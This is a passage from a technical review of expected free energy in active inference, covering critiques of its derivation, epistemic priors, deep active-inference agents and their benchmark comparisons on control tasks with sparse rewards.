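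Supporters also claim that EFE follows from the free-energy principle. In the usual argument, an organism that minimizes free energy must expect its own plans to do so too, and because the future is uncertain, it can only minimize the expected value. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley objected that this argument leads to a different quantity. They took variational free energy, moved it into the future and averaged over predicted observations. For hidden states alone, their "free energy of the future" and EFE are

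FEF(u) = E[ln q(s | o, u) − ln p̃(o, s)]

G(u) = E[ln q(s | u) − ln p̃(o, s)]

FEF contains the belief after the observation, and EFE contains the belief before it. The difference between them is exactly the expected information gain, so EFE is FEF minus that gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is in EFE "by construction". They also rewrite FEF as

FEF(u) = −E[ln p̃(o | s)] + E[KL(q(s | o, u) ‖ q(s | u))],

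in which information has a positive sign and counts as a cost. It is the complexity term of variational free energy, which discourages beliefs from moving. The 0.37 nats that the glimpse added to the free energy of a past observation would count against looking under FEF, but they count in its favor under EFE.

Whether FEF penalizes exploration depends on how we split the biased model. The split used here combines a preferred observation rule with the agent's predictions of the state. If we instead split the model into preferences over observations and exact beliefs, as in the usual derivation of EFE, FEF reduces to the preference term, which is 1.0 for staying and 1.2 for looking. The agent then ignores information instead of avoiding it. Minimizing FEF gives the agent no reason to explore in either case, so the main objection stands.

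A second part of the objection concerns bounds. Variational free energy is never smaller than surprise, so reducing it limits surprise. FEF is likewise never smaller than the expected surprise of future observations, measured against the preferences. With accurate beliefs, EFE is never larger than that expected surprise, so reducing EFE does not limit it. In the example, looking instead of staying lowers EFE from 1.0 to 0.83 but raises expected surprise from 1.0 to 1.2.

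Millidge and colleagues proposed a replacement, the free energy of the expected future. It is the KL divergence from the agent's predicted future to its desired one, and it becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known. It equals EFE minus ambiguity, so the agent also seeks out unpredictable observations. They present this as an additional exploratory term, but it is a weakness when the unpredictability is only noise. The new score is the table's risk column, where the reliable glimpse and the broken sensor both get 0.51, while EFE gives them different scores. Millidge's *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) later generalized the contrast into a division between "evidence" and "divergence" objectives to explain where exploration comes from.

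### The reply: epistemic priors

De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues answered by keeping variational free energy and changing the model. Besides the preferences, they add three epistemic priors, which make informative futures more probable in the agent's model:

p̃(u) ∝ exp(H[q(s | u)])

p̃(s) ∝ exp(−E[H(q(o | s, θ))])

p̃(o, s) ∝ exp(KL(q(θ | o, s) ‖ q(θ | s)))

The free energy of the enlarged model is the average EFE of the plans plus a complexity term, up to a constant. This follows because free energy contains the negative logarithm of the model, so each prior adds its exponent with the sign reversed. The first prior adds −H[q(s | u)], which combines with the preference cost to form the risk over states. The second adds the ambiguity, and the third subtracts the novelty. The remaining term is the complexity, which is zero if the agent's beliefs about the future match its model's predictions.

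Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in a later version of the paper, tested the priors in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that reveals which arm. The agent with epistemic priors visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Two versions without them never visited the cue and chose the correct arm about half the time. In a larger task, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, the priors gave no advantage over a correction for planning alone. The agent succeeded in 89% of episodes in both cases, and in 4% with neither the priors nor the correction. The correction is necessary because ordinary inference, when it starts from the assumption that the goal will be reached, can conclude that chance events will turn out well.

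The theorem shows that the tools of variational inference can carry out EFE planning, which is useful, but it doesn't explain why an agent should have the epistemic priors this requires. That is weaker than De Vries's conclusion that choosing plans by EFE "does not introduce a new principle" beyond variational inference. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the priors to produce EFE. One could add almost any cost to free energy in this way, by making the prior probability of a plan proportional to exp(−cost). The priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that inference is supposed to produce, so the agent has to find beliefs and priors that are consistent with each other. Nuijten and colleagues report that this search converged reliably in their tests.

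De Vries also offers a more physical argument. In a large agent made of many smaller ones, random internal fluctuations average out. The remaining uncertainty is about the environment, and de Vries argues that this gives rise to the drive for information. The argument assumes that the agent as a whole responds almost deterministically to its senses, which does not follow from minimizing free energy.

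Later versions of the theory need more than added priors. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the priors to separate groups of parameters, and notes that proper planning also requires an entropy correction to the free energy. The planner for learned models includes both the priors and the correction. One of its terms rewards the entropy of the next latent state, which is the sum of the randomness of the transition and the information about the transition parameters. Nuijten and de Vries's model has the same randomness everywhere, so only the information affects the choice of plan. In a model with more randomness in some transitions than in others, the same term would also reward randomness, and an agent in the two-room grid would have a reason to leave the object moving.

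### How EFE differs from IC2

IC2's reward, −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄ₜ), closely resembles the negative of the risk over states. The latent visitation q̄ₜ replaces the preference prior, so the agent's own history determines what it aims for. IC2 rewards the entropy of the current belief, whereas the epistemic terms of EFE reward only the entropy that an observation is expected to remove. An agent that hides and keeps a vague belief therefore gets no reward from those terms.

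Those terms do not reward stopping an object. In the four-cell example, they give the watcher 2 bits (1.39 nats) per step and the tagger nothing, so the incentive for control normally has to come from the preference prior. Suppose the prior favors images of the particle in one cell, and the tagger has frozen it there. The tagger scores better than the watcher only if the prior gives that cell a probability above about 0.68. Below that, the agent scores better by letting the particle jump and watching it. With IC2, the designer doesn't have to pick a cell, because whichever cell the particle stops in comes to dominate the latent visitation.

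## Can expected free energy be trained into a policy or searched with a tree?

An agent with four actions has about a million ten-step plans to choose from. To score each plan by expected free energy (EFE), it has to predict states, observations and changes of belief. Deep agents avoid scoring every plan in two ways. Some train a network to estimate the EFE that follows each action, much as ordinary reinforcement learning estimates future reward. Others simulate a limited number of futures and focus on the promising ones. Both methods produce agents that learn their tasks, but it is much less clear that EFE's information terms help. Several designs leave them out, and the two studies that compared agents with and without them found about the same scores.

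### Reaching a goal without looking ahead

Ueltzhöffer's agent minimizes variational free energy, the loss for observations it has already made, summed over episodes of 30 steps. It never computes EFE. In the valley task, the car's engine can push with a force of at most 0.03, and gravity pulls back with a force of 0.05 where the slope gets steep, so the car first has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The agent observes the car's position with noise and can't observe its speed.

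Ueltzhöffer encoded the goal in the agent's latent state. The first of its ten latent numbers always equals about a tenth of the sensed position x, and for the last ten steps the prior on that number has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The agent's belief about the number has the same standard deviation as the prior, so the KL divergence between them is 50(x − 1)² nats per step. At each of those steps, a car at its starting point of −0.5 adds 112.5 nats to the free energy, and a car at 0.9 adds 0.5. The prior therefore penalizes the squared distance from the target, as is standard in control engineering.

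To train such an agent by ordinary gradient descent, one would have to differentiate through the physics of the valley, which the agent doesn't know. Ueltzhöffer used an evolution strategy instead. For each update, the computer draws 10,000 random variations of the agent's parameters, runs each through one episode and estimates the gradient as

∇F ≈ (1/n) Σ F(θᵢ) εᵢ / σ,

where F(θᵢ) is the free energy of variation i, εᵢ is the random noise that produced it and σ is the size of the noise. The average parameters then move towards variations with low free energy.

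The agent first drove straight at the slope and got stuck. After about 250 updates it discovered the backward swing. By 30,000 updates, which took less than three and a half hours on one graphics card, it swung left briefly, climbed to the target and stayed there.

This objective does not reward expected information, though Ueltzhöffer suggests that an agent which improves its world model will also be curious. The trained model had gaps. When Ueltzhöffer had it predict the car's path for the usual actions shifted by ten steps, it predicted that the car would stay still at first, despite a strong push to the left. The agent had settled on one trajectory early and had seen little else.

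### A critic that predicts expected free energy

Millidge (2019), in *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients*, brought EFE into a deep agent by borrowing the actor-critic method from reinforcement learning. The critic is a network G(s, a) that estimates the total EFE from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. It never unrolls a plan. After each real step, training moves the estimate towards

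−r + (information term) + G(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received and G(s′, a′) is the critic's own estimate for the next step. In the cart-pole task, an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for every step it lasts. Suppose the critic estimates −8 for an action, the agent earns 1, and the critic estimates −9 for the next step. Leaving information aside, the target is −10, so the estimate of −8 was too high.

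The reward appears in the formula because Millidge set the preference prior proportional to exp(r). This made the agent easy to compare with ordinary ones but abandoned the idea that an active-inference agent has its own preferences.

The actor is a policy network that learns to give each action a probability proportional to exp(−G), the rule described earlier for choosing among plans, with a precision of 1. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the policy to these probabilities. That divergence includes the policy's negative entropy, so training favors varied actions as well as actions with a low G, as estimated by the critic. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning methods, which were developed separately, add the same entropy bonus.

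Millidge compared the active-inference agent with Q-learning and actor-critic agents in 20 runs of 15,000 episodes each. On cart-pole, its average score reached the maximum of 500, while the other two averaged less. Most runs of every agent reached 500, but in some the policy suddenly put all its probability on one action, and the pole fell almost at once. The active-inference agent recovered from these collapses more often than the others. It also beat them on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum. On Lunar Lander it was about level with them but behind a simpler policy-gradient method.

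Millidge then removed parts of the agent one at a time. Without the entropy bonus, the cart-pole average fell to about that of the actor-critic agent. Removing the information term made little or no difference on any of the three tasks. Millidge offers several explanations. Random actions may explore enough in tasks this simple, and the critic's estimates may be too unstable for a small extra term to matter. The term also faded quickly, because the world model's errors fell to near zero long before the policy had settled, while the reward stayed at 1 per step.

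The choice of tasks is probably the main reason. In all three, the agent observes the full state, so it has no hidden state to learn about. Millidge's information term measures the gap between the predicted next state and the observed one, so it is related to the prediction-error rewards used for curiosity. The ablation is good evidence that the entropy bonus explains this agent's advantage, but it is weak evidence about how useful information is when part of the state is hidden.

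*Deep Active Inference for Partially Observable MDPs* (van der Himst and Lanillos, 2020) applies the same design to a version of cart-pole in which the agent sees only a small color image. A pretrained autoencoder compresses the last four frames into a belief over 32 latent numbers, each with a mean and a variance. The critic and the policy both receive the means and variances, so in principle the critic can value the same best guess differently when the agent is less sure of it. In this task, though, the four frames show everything that matters, including how fast the pole is falling.

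The preference is again the task reward. In ten runs of 5,000 episodes, the agent clearly outperformed DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent, when both received the true state, and its results varied less between runs. When both received pixels, they performed about equally well. Van der Himst and Lanillos note that their agent depends on a good latent code at every stage, whereas DQN reached the same performance without one. They expected the code to help in more complex environments. A follow-up from the same group, *Deep Active Inference for Pixel-Based Discrete Control* (van Hoeffelen and Lanillos, 2021), tested a similar agent on a car-racing game and found that it performed comparably to deep Q-learning but worse than other agents with world models.

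The pixel agent does not test the value of information either. Its published formula adds the information term, a KL divergence, to a score that the agent minimizes, so a large change of belief counts against an action. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) later critiqued agents of this kind.

### From states to beliefs

A critic for EFE should really estimate a value for each belief, as the earlier recursion does. Malekzadeh and Plataniotis (2022), in *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for problems with continuous states, actions and observations and no final step. They replaced the fixed plan with a policy that chooses each action from the current belief. Their objective combines reward, information gain about the hidden state and the entropy of the policy. In the notation of that recursion, an objective of this kind has the form

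G(b) = Σₐ π(a | b) { C(b, a) − I(b, a) + α ln π(a | b) + γ E[G(b′)] },

where α is the weight of the entropy bonus and γ is the discount factor.

Malekzadeh and Plataniotis proved that a form of policy iteration converges to the best policy for their objective. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the current policy's value and using that estimate to improve the policy. Because the extended expected free energy (EFE) behaves like a negative value function, existing actor-critic algorithms such as soft actor-critic and Dreamer can be adapted to it, and the task reward becomes optional. On simulated Roboschool robot tasks where part of the state was hidden or noisy, the resulting agent learned faster and reached higher final scores than the methods they compared it with.

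This is a better setting for testing information gain than cart-pole with the full state visible. But the objective adds both an information-gain bonus and an entropy bonus to the reward, so you can't tell from a higher total score which one helped. In Millidge's agent, the entropy bonus was the one that helped.

### Imagined rollouts in a small tree

A critic learns slowly from experience, and the quality of its estimates depends on its training. An agent with a world model can instead simulate plans before acting. In the hill-climbing task described earlier, Çatal and colleagues limited the number of plans their agent had to compare. It considers only full throttle to the left or right, holds each choice for 30 steps and looks three choices ahead. This gives eight branches over 90 steps, compared with about 10²⁷ if the agent could switch at every step. The agent carries out the first action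 of the best branch, takes in the new observation and builds the tree again, so its actual behavior can be more flexible than any plan it considered.

The preference comes from a demonstration. A person drove the car to the top, and the latent state at the end of that drive became the center of a Gaussian preference over states. For each branch, the agent adds up

KL(predicted states ‖ preferred states) + (1/ρ) · H(predicted observations),

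where ρ sets how cautious the agent is. When the car starts with an unknown speed, driving right at once sometimes reaches the top and sometimes doesn't, while backing up first nearly always works. With ρ above 1 the agent gambles on driving right. With ρ at 0.1 it backs up first.

Çatal and colleagues describe the second term as resolving uncertainty, but it makes the agent avoid uncertainty. In EFE with preferences over states, the second term is ambiguity, the entropy of the observation when the state is known. In a longer paper from the same year, *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference*, Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the agent instead uses the total entropy of the observation, which is an upper bound on ambiguity. The difference between the two is the information that the observation gives about the state. In the earlier example, the 90%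 reliable glimpse has an ambiguity of 0.33 nats and a total entropy of 0.69, the same total as the broken sensor, so this score gives the agent no reason to prefer the working sensor.

The entropy term was still useful. Even when the car always started at rest, the KL term alone favored driving right and getting stuck, because backing up moves the car away from its preferred state and is penalized at every step. The agent chose the plan that works only when entropy was weighted heavily. The car therefore reached the top partly because that plan happened to have predictable observations.

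The world model learns from recorded data before the agent does any planning, so the data has to cover what the agent would otherwise find by exploring. For the hill task, the data came from a car that picked its throttle at random. Çatal and colleagues trained each agent ten times and tested it 100 times. With 100 or 1,000 training episodes, the agent reached the top consistently, and they estimate that it needed about a tenth as much experience as DQN. With a single training episode, it succeeded only if the car had reached the top by chance in that episode.

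Çatal and colleagues also tested the method on the car-racing game. The model learned from seven human drives, and the preferred state came from the first frame, which shows the car in the middle of a straight road. The agent handled sharp corners well and sometimes cut shallow ones. After about ten episodes of data, it scored well compared with DQN agents trained on up to 1,000. That comparison favors the planner, since DQN had to learn good driving by trial and error. The best value of ρ was 0.0001. They attribute this to the task suiting a greedy agent, but in their formula such a small ρ makes the agent extremely cautious.

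In a last test, a wheeled robot in a warehouse laboratory used its camera images to plan whether to go straight, left or right. It had learned from recorded drives, and its preferred observation was a view from the middle of an aisle. In the reported run, it turned from a random starting position, drove down the middle of the aisle, and recovered when someone pushed it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

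*Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (Fountas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) presents the most complete of the early agents. The agent estimates all three terms of EFE, including the information about the model's parameters, and expands its search tree along the branches that look promising.

To estimate uncertainty about the parameters, the agent uses dropout, which switches off random units in a network. Each pattern of missing units gives a slightly different model, so one network can serve as an ensemble. The information about the parameters is then the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose half of the sampled models give a pixel a 0.9 chance of being white and the other half give it 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.33. Observing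 the pixel should therefore give 0.37 nats of information about which models are right. As with ensemble disagreement, plain randomness in the observation would add no information about the parameters.

The search repeats a simple loop:

1. The agent starts from its present latent state and follows a path through the states it has already imagined. At each state it favors actions with a high value of U(s, a) = −G(s, a) + c · Q(a | s) / (1 + N(s, a)). G is the current estimate of EFE, Q is the probability that the habit network gives the action, N counts earlier tries and c sets the weight of exploration. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, which the search needs because low EFE is better.)
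2. When the path arrives at a state that is new to the tree, the habit network proposes the next actions and the world model predicts where they lead, three transitions deep. A transition covers three or five steps of the simulation.
3. The agent computes the EFE of the new part of the path and passes it back to update the estimates at every state along the way.
4. The loop stops when one action has received a large enough share of the visits, or after a fixed number of rounds.
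5. The agent draws its real action with probabilities equal to the shares of visits.

The second part of U keeps the search from settling on one action too early. Suppose one action has an estimated EFE of 1.0, a habit probability of 0.6 and nine earlier tries. With c at 1, its U is −1.0 + 0.06 = −0.94. Another action has an estimated EFE of 1.1, a habit probability of 0.4 and one earlier try, so its U is −1.1 + 0.20 = −0.90. The search is slightly more likely to try the second action, although its estimated EFE is worse so far.

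The habit network is a policy that learns to reproduce the actions the search has chosen. It makes later searches more efficient by directing them to likely actions. The agent can also act on habit alone, without searching. It therefore combines two answers to the problem of too many plans, a trained policy and a tree search. When the habit network's choices differ from the search's, the agent lowers the precision of its transition model, so that it learns the details of a situation only once it has some idea of what to do there.

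The first test was a sorting game in which the agent moves a simple shape in four directions and has to push it across the bottom edge of the picture at a place that depends on the shape. Fountas and colleagues used the reward as the log-preference over observations. They compared an agent that pursued reward alone with agents trained on three versions of the EFE: the full version, one without the parameter term, and one with less weight on the reward. All the agents collected about the same reward, but the EFE agents explored more and learned to predict the reward more accurately. In these comparisons the agents looked only one step ahead, because the full search took about four days to produce learning curves that otherwise took ten hours.

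The second test used the three-dimensional Animal-AI environment, where the agent had to reach green objects and avoid red ones. It planned paths around the red objects. When the experimenters cut off its vision at random moments, it carried on for a while by predicting from its last latent state, but did worse the longer the interruption lasted. It had little besides that state to rely on, because its belief about the present comes from the current image and its transition network has no memory of earlier states.

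The training data for Animal-AI came from a fixed rule, to move towards the greenest pixels, so the information terms had no part in collecting it. Together with the equal rewards in the sorting game, this leaves the practical case for the full EFE weak. Fountas and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the full EFE has any advantage over reward alone when the goal is to maximize reward, and say they mean their agent mainly as a model of biological intelligence.

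The agent stops searching early when the most-visited action's share of visits exceeds an even share by more than a threshold. In the sorting game, performance peaked at a threshold of about 0.8, but with four actions the excess can be at most 0.75. If the published rule matches the program, the agent did best when it never stopped early and always used its full 300 rounds. In Animal-AI, performance peaked with 16 rounds and a threshold of 0.1.

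### A picture as the goal

Using the task reward as the preference makes an EFE agent easy to test but leaves open whether the agent can work without a reward. In *Contrastive Active Inference*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021) instead gave their agent a picture of the desired outcome.

Comparing predicted images with a goal picture pixel by pixel gives the agent very little guidance. A robot arm takes up only a few pixels, so a picture of the arm in entirely the wrong position is almost identical to the goal. The pixel-based agent gave one such position a score of 0.98, compared with 1.00 for the goal itself.

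Contrastive learning avoids predicting images. A network gives a match score f(o, s) to an image o and a latent state s. Training raises the score for an image and its own latent state and lowers it for images from other moments and other episodes. The agent then values an imagined state s by

f(goal, s) − ln (average of exp f(o, s) over other images).

A state that scores 3 for its match with the goal and 0 for its match with the other images has a value of 3, while a state that scores 3 for every image has a value of 0. The agent therefore looks for states that resemble the goal but few other images. An actor and a network that estimates future value learn from imagined paths of 6 to 10 steps, as in Dreamer.

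Mazzaglia and colleagues' objective has no reward for information. EFE averages over the observations the agent predicts, but they average over the preferred ones and assume that the predicted states match the world model's dynamics. These choices leave a score for matching the goal and a bonus for varied actions. They compare the part of the match score that involves other images to avoiding ambiguity.

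They tested the contrastive agent against Dreamer, which had access to the task reward, and against a pixel-based active-inference agent with otherwise similar networks. In an empty 6 × 6 grid, where the goal picture showed the agent standing on a green square, the contrastive agent performed about as well as Dreamer. In an 8 × 8 grid, it reached the goal twice as consistently as the pixel-based agent and came close to Dreamer. In the Reacher task, where a two-jointed arm must put its tip inside a sphere, the contrastive agent reached stable high rewards fastest, and the pixel-based agent failed in every run.

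In a version of Reacher with a video playing in the background and small changes in color and camera angle, Dreamer failed because its model used up its capacity on reconstructing the background. The contrastive agent succeeded even though its goal picture had the original plain background. A contrastive version of Dreamer also succeeded, so the success came mostly from how the latent state was learned and little from active inference itself. The network that links images to states needs about 14 times fewer operations than one that reconstructs images. The contrastive agent trained 16% faster than Dreamer, while the pixel-based agent took more than three times as long as Dreamer.

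Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that an agent that has never seen its goal may settle for the most similar state it has seen. In the 8 × 8 grid, the agent gave high values to all four corners, although only one contained the green square. They dropped the information terms of expected free energy, which encourage exploration, and propose adding a separate method for collecting exploratory data.

### A robot with abstract actions

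In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference with a Temporally Hierarchical World Model*, Fujii and Murata (2025) keep the information about the hidden state and calculate it while the robot is working. They object that earlier agents with expected free energy trained into a policy often neglected exploration.

Their world model has a slow and a fast layer, each with a memory and a random part. The slow layer represents things like the stage of a task, while the fast layer follows details of the movement. A second network compresses whole sequences of motor commands into abstract actions, each a sum of two entries from learned codebooks. Two codebooks of eight entries, for example, would give 64 abstract actions. A third network predicts the state of the slow layer after each abstract action, without simulating the steps in between. The robot can then calculate the EFE of every abstract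 action, choose the one with the lowest EFE and decode it into motor commands. It doesn't need a tree, but it looks only one abstract action ahead.

The score has two terms. The first is the information that the predicted observation would give about the random part of the fast layer. The second is the squared difference between the predicted observation and a goal observation. A weight sets the balance between the two terms. The score does not account for uncertainty about the model's parameters.

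The test used a real robot arm in front of a dish, a pan and a pot with a lid. The scene also contained a blue ball, a red ball or both. A closed pot hides any ball inside from the camera until the robot lifts the lid. People operated the arm remotely to demonstrate eight kinds of movement, in sequences of two, and the networks learned from five demonstrations of each valid sequence. Fujii and Murata report that the robot had high success rates across a range of tasks and switched between pursuing its goal and exploring when the situation was uncertain.

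Information terms ought to matter here because the robot cannot reliably reach some goals without first gathering information. But the robot chooses from behavior that people have demonstrated, so it does not have to invent the exploratory movements. The experiment therefore tests whether EFE can select a useful exploratory movement at the right moment, and leaves open whether an agent could learn such movements by itself.

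### Active inference without a world model

In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) instead remove the model of how states change. They judge that active inference "has not delivered major practical gains" in the best reinforcement-learning systems, and that most attempts have rederived known exploration bonuses such as information gain.

Akgül and colleagues start from a different reading of the preference prior. In the usual derivation of EFE, the biased model combines the preferred observations with the agent's beliefs about which states would explain them. They instead treat the preference as an intervention, in the causal-inference sense, which sets the distribution of observations from outside. An observation set this way carries no information about the latent state, so the information term disappears and a plan's score depends only on how well the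 predicted outcomes match the preferences. In the earlier example, an agent that follows this reading would stay instead of looking.

The remaining objective fits into distributional reinforcement learning, in which the critic learns the whole distribution of future reward. By learning the quantiles of the total, the critic can distinguish an action that always yields 5 from one that yields 0 or 10 with equal probability. An ordinary critic learns only the average, which is 5 for both. The distribution summarizes what the agent needs to know about future states, and the critic can learn it from real transitions, so the agent needs no separate prediction of how states change. Each update combines the reward just received with the discounted distribution for the next state, and the errors shrink by the discount factor each time.

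The only part of active inference left in the algorithm is a probabilistic encoder that groups similar states and actions in a latent space, where the critic does its matching. Akgül and colleagues report substantial gains from this simple change across many small discrete problems and continuous-control tasks. The agent observes the state of its environment directly and has a reward function. Its success is evidence that a well-organized latent space helps learning, which is a different claim from the one that first made EFE attractive.

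The table lists the designs by how they choose actions and what they keep of the original theory. Here, a belief means any distribution over latent states that represent something the agent cannot observe directly.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Information terms | Belief over hidden states | Task reward as preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ueltzhöffer | Policy trained by an evolution strategy | None | Yes, from the last latent state and new observations | No, a target position |
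| Millidge | Critic and policy | Prediction gap, with little effect | No, the state is visible | Yes |
| Van der Himst and Lanillos | Critic and policy | State, but counted as a cost | Yes, from the last four frames | Yes |
| Malekzadeh and Plataniotis | Critic and policy over beliefs | State | Yes | Yes, but optional |
| Çatal and colleagues | Small search tree | None; a penalty on uncertain observations | Yes, from the last latent state, action and observation | No, a demonstrated or chosen state |
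| Fountas and colleagues | Monte Carlo tree search and habit network | State and parameters | Yes, from the current image | Yes |
| Mazzaglia and colleagues | Value network and policy | None | Yes, with a recurrent memory | No, a goal picture |
| Fujii and Murata | Scores every abstract action | State | Yes, with a slow and a fast memory | No, a goal observation |
| Akgül and colleagues | Distributional critic and policy | None | No, a latent code for visible states | Yes |

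## Does planning with expected free energy find goals that other agents miss?

A sparse reward is the same everywhere except at the goal, so an agent learns nothing from it until it has reached the goal once. Expected free energy (EFE) should be most useful in tasks with sparse rewards, because its information terms give the agent a reason to explore before any reward arrives. In several experiments, agents with these terms reached goals that the same agents without them never found. It is much less clear that EFE helps agents find goals better than any other good reward for information does.

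### Sparse rewards before 2026

The agent in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) planned with the free energy of the expected future, the replacement for EFE described earlier. Its world model was an ensemble of neural networks. The agent chose each action using a search called the cross-entropy method. It drew 700 random action sequences of 30 steps, scored them with the model, and drew new sequences similar to the best 70. After seven rounds, it carried out the first action and started again.

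The agent observed the true state of its environment, so it could seek information only about the model's parameters. Its preference was a Gaussian with a variance of 1, centered on the highest possible reward. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, a step at the goal is worth only half a nat more than any other step. The reward model had the same noise everywhere, so ambiguity was constant and, in practice, the score ranked plans in the same order as expected free energy would.

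In a sparse-reward version of the valley task, the agent that planned with expected free energy found the goal in its first episode and kept reaching it. Two comparison agents usually failed over 25 episodes. One pursued only reward, and the other also received a bonus for actions whose outcomes the model predicted with high variance. That variance includes randomness as well as what the model has yet to learn, so the comparison with the second agent shows only that a cruder bonus did worse.

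In a second sparse task, the agent had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. All three agents learned it in about 20 episodes, and Tschantz and colleagues suspect that random actions find this goal easily enough. Their agent beat soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method without a world model, at making a simulated cheetah run and flip. Those tasks gave informative rewards at every step, and Tschantz and colleagues did not compare their agent with the reward-only agent on them, so the advantage may have come from planning with a model.

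*Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Schneider, Belousov and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder test, in which a simulated robot arm had to push a ball up a tilted table to a target it didn't know about. The ball rolls away if the robot drops it, so the robot has to learn to balance it before it can find any reward. A robot with the information term found the target, but one without it didn't in 10,000 episodes on a plain table or in 30,000 on a table with holes, where the ball rarely got past the lower holes.

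A follow-up, *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (Schneider, Belousov and colleagues, 2022), added comparisons with three established methods: PETS, which plans with an ensemble and the cross-entropy method but has no reward for information; MBPO, which uses a learned model to generate extra training data for a policy; and SAC. None of the three found the target in either simulation. A real robot then learned the task from scratch in about 21 hours. After 5,000 steps it could balance the ball but had not found the target, after 30,000 it had located the reward, and by 150,000 it could hold the ball there repeatedly.

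The information term alone was not enough. Once the robot had explored the area around its starting point, nothing nearby was informative any more, and nearly all the random plans scored the same. The robot then stopped moving to avoid a small penalty for large actions. Schneider and colleagues solved this by starting each search partly from plans the robot had made earlier in similar situations. They report that the robot could not solve the tasks without this memory.

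They also tried a second measure of information, called lautum information, which swaps the two beliefs in the KL divergence. It is not the information term of EFE, yet it solved the plain table in every run and the table with holes in four runs out of five. The balance between reward and information needed tuning in both cases. For the usual measure, a constant weight of one million worked. For lautum information, no constant weight worked on the table with holes, so the weight had to rise with the best reward so far. (The main formula applies this weight to the information, but raising it was meant to make the robot pursue reward more, which makes sense only if it multiplies the reward.)

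### One planning step

These agents compared random plans, whereas the agent in Nuijten and de Vries's November 2026 study improves a plan by gradient descent. It starts with random networks and no data, and it has no trained policy or value function. It plans 40 steps ahead, specifying for each step an average action, a spread around it, and a correction that depends on the simulated state.

The agent tests a plan on 16 simulated trajectories. For each one, it draws a starting state from its current belief and one set of last-layer weights from its belief about the model, which it keeps for all 40 steps. It then adds up the cost of every step:

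ℓ = −r(y) − (information about the transition weights) − (information about the observation weights)

Here r(y) is the reward for the predicted observation. The Bayesian last layers give both information terms in closed form, so the agent uses sampling only to average over trajectories. The observation weights determine how the model turns a latent state into an observation.

Every operation in the simulation is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to each planned action would change the average cost. It takes ten gradient steps from the previous plan, moved forward by one step, and ten from a fresh plan. It keeps the better of the two resulting plans, carries out the most probable first action, updates its belief with the new observation and plans again. Every 100 steps it retrains its networks on everything it has observed.

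Ten gradient steps don't find the best plan. More steps would lower the estimated expected free energy by another 0.1 to 4.3 nats, but estimates from 16 trajectories typically vary by 1.4 to 7.6 nats. Each plan starts from the previous one, so the improvements accumulate over an episode.

The sparse reward is

r(y) = ln(0.001 + exp(−d² / 2s²)),

where d is the distance from the goal and s is the width of the goal region. The reward is about 0 at the goal, −0.5 at a distance of one width and −6.6 at four widths, and it never falls below −6.9. A pendulum that can't reach the top within 40 steps therefore costs about 276 nats whatever the agent does, and information decides between the plans.

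In the pendulum measurements given earlier, an unfamiliar route is worth about 2.7 nats more than a familiar one over 40 steps, while a single step at the goal is worth 6.9 nats. The agent therefore mostly stops exploring once it can foresee reaching the goal, even if nobody lowers an exploration weight.

### Four tasks in ten episodes

Nuijten and de Vries tested the agent on four simulated control tasks. In the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the agent has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. Mountain car is the valley task, and in acrobot the agent has to raise the tip of a two-jointed pendulum above a line. Every method ran for ten episodes of 300 to 500 steps with each of ten random seeds.

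The expected free energy agent was compared with PETS, MBPO, SAC and a version of PETS that received a bonus for disagreement among its networks. The weight on this bonus was the best of four for each task. The expected free energy agent was also run without its information terms. The table gives the percentage of steps in the goal region during the tenth episode.

| Agent | Pendulum | Mountain car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
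|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFE | 75 | 38 | 21 | 89 |
| EFE without information terms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| PETS | 0 | 0 | 3 | 42 |
| PETS with tuned bonus | 27 | 33 | 13 | 42 |
| MBPO | 23 | 21 | 2 | 30 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Random actions | 3 | 32 | 3 | 5 |

The EFE agent has the highest average on every task, tying with its reduced version on the cart-pole. On the acrobot, it repeatedly swings the tip above the line but never learns to balance it there. Its performance held up in longer runs. Over episodes 91 to 100, it spent 82% of its steps in the goal region on the pendulum, 90% on the cart-pole, and 28% on each of the other two tasks.

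SAC's scores are weak evidence of its abilities, because methods without a world model normally need far more than the 3,000 to 5,000 steps available here. The comparisons with PETS and with the reduced agent are more informative.

Without the information terms, the agent never reached the goal in its tenth episode on three of the tasks. Even random actions did better. When every simulated trajectory misses the goal, the reward has no gradient, so the planner has no basis for changing its plan and the agent stays near its starting point. By the tenth episode, the agent without these terms had visited 0.2% of the cells in a grid of the acrobot's possible states, compared with 17% for the full agent. On the pendulum, the figures were 26% and 58%.

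The mountain car task shows how the reduced agent can get stuck. With five of the ten seeds, it reached the goal in the first episode, while its model was still mostly random and its plans were poor. It never reached the goal after the second episode. It had explored by accident because its model was inaccurate, and it stopped exploring as the model improved.

Any agent soon observes the goal in the cart-pole task without deliberate exploration, because the pole is light enough that uniformly random actions swing it through the upright position in half of all episodes.

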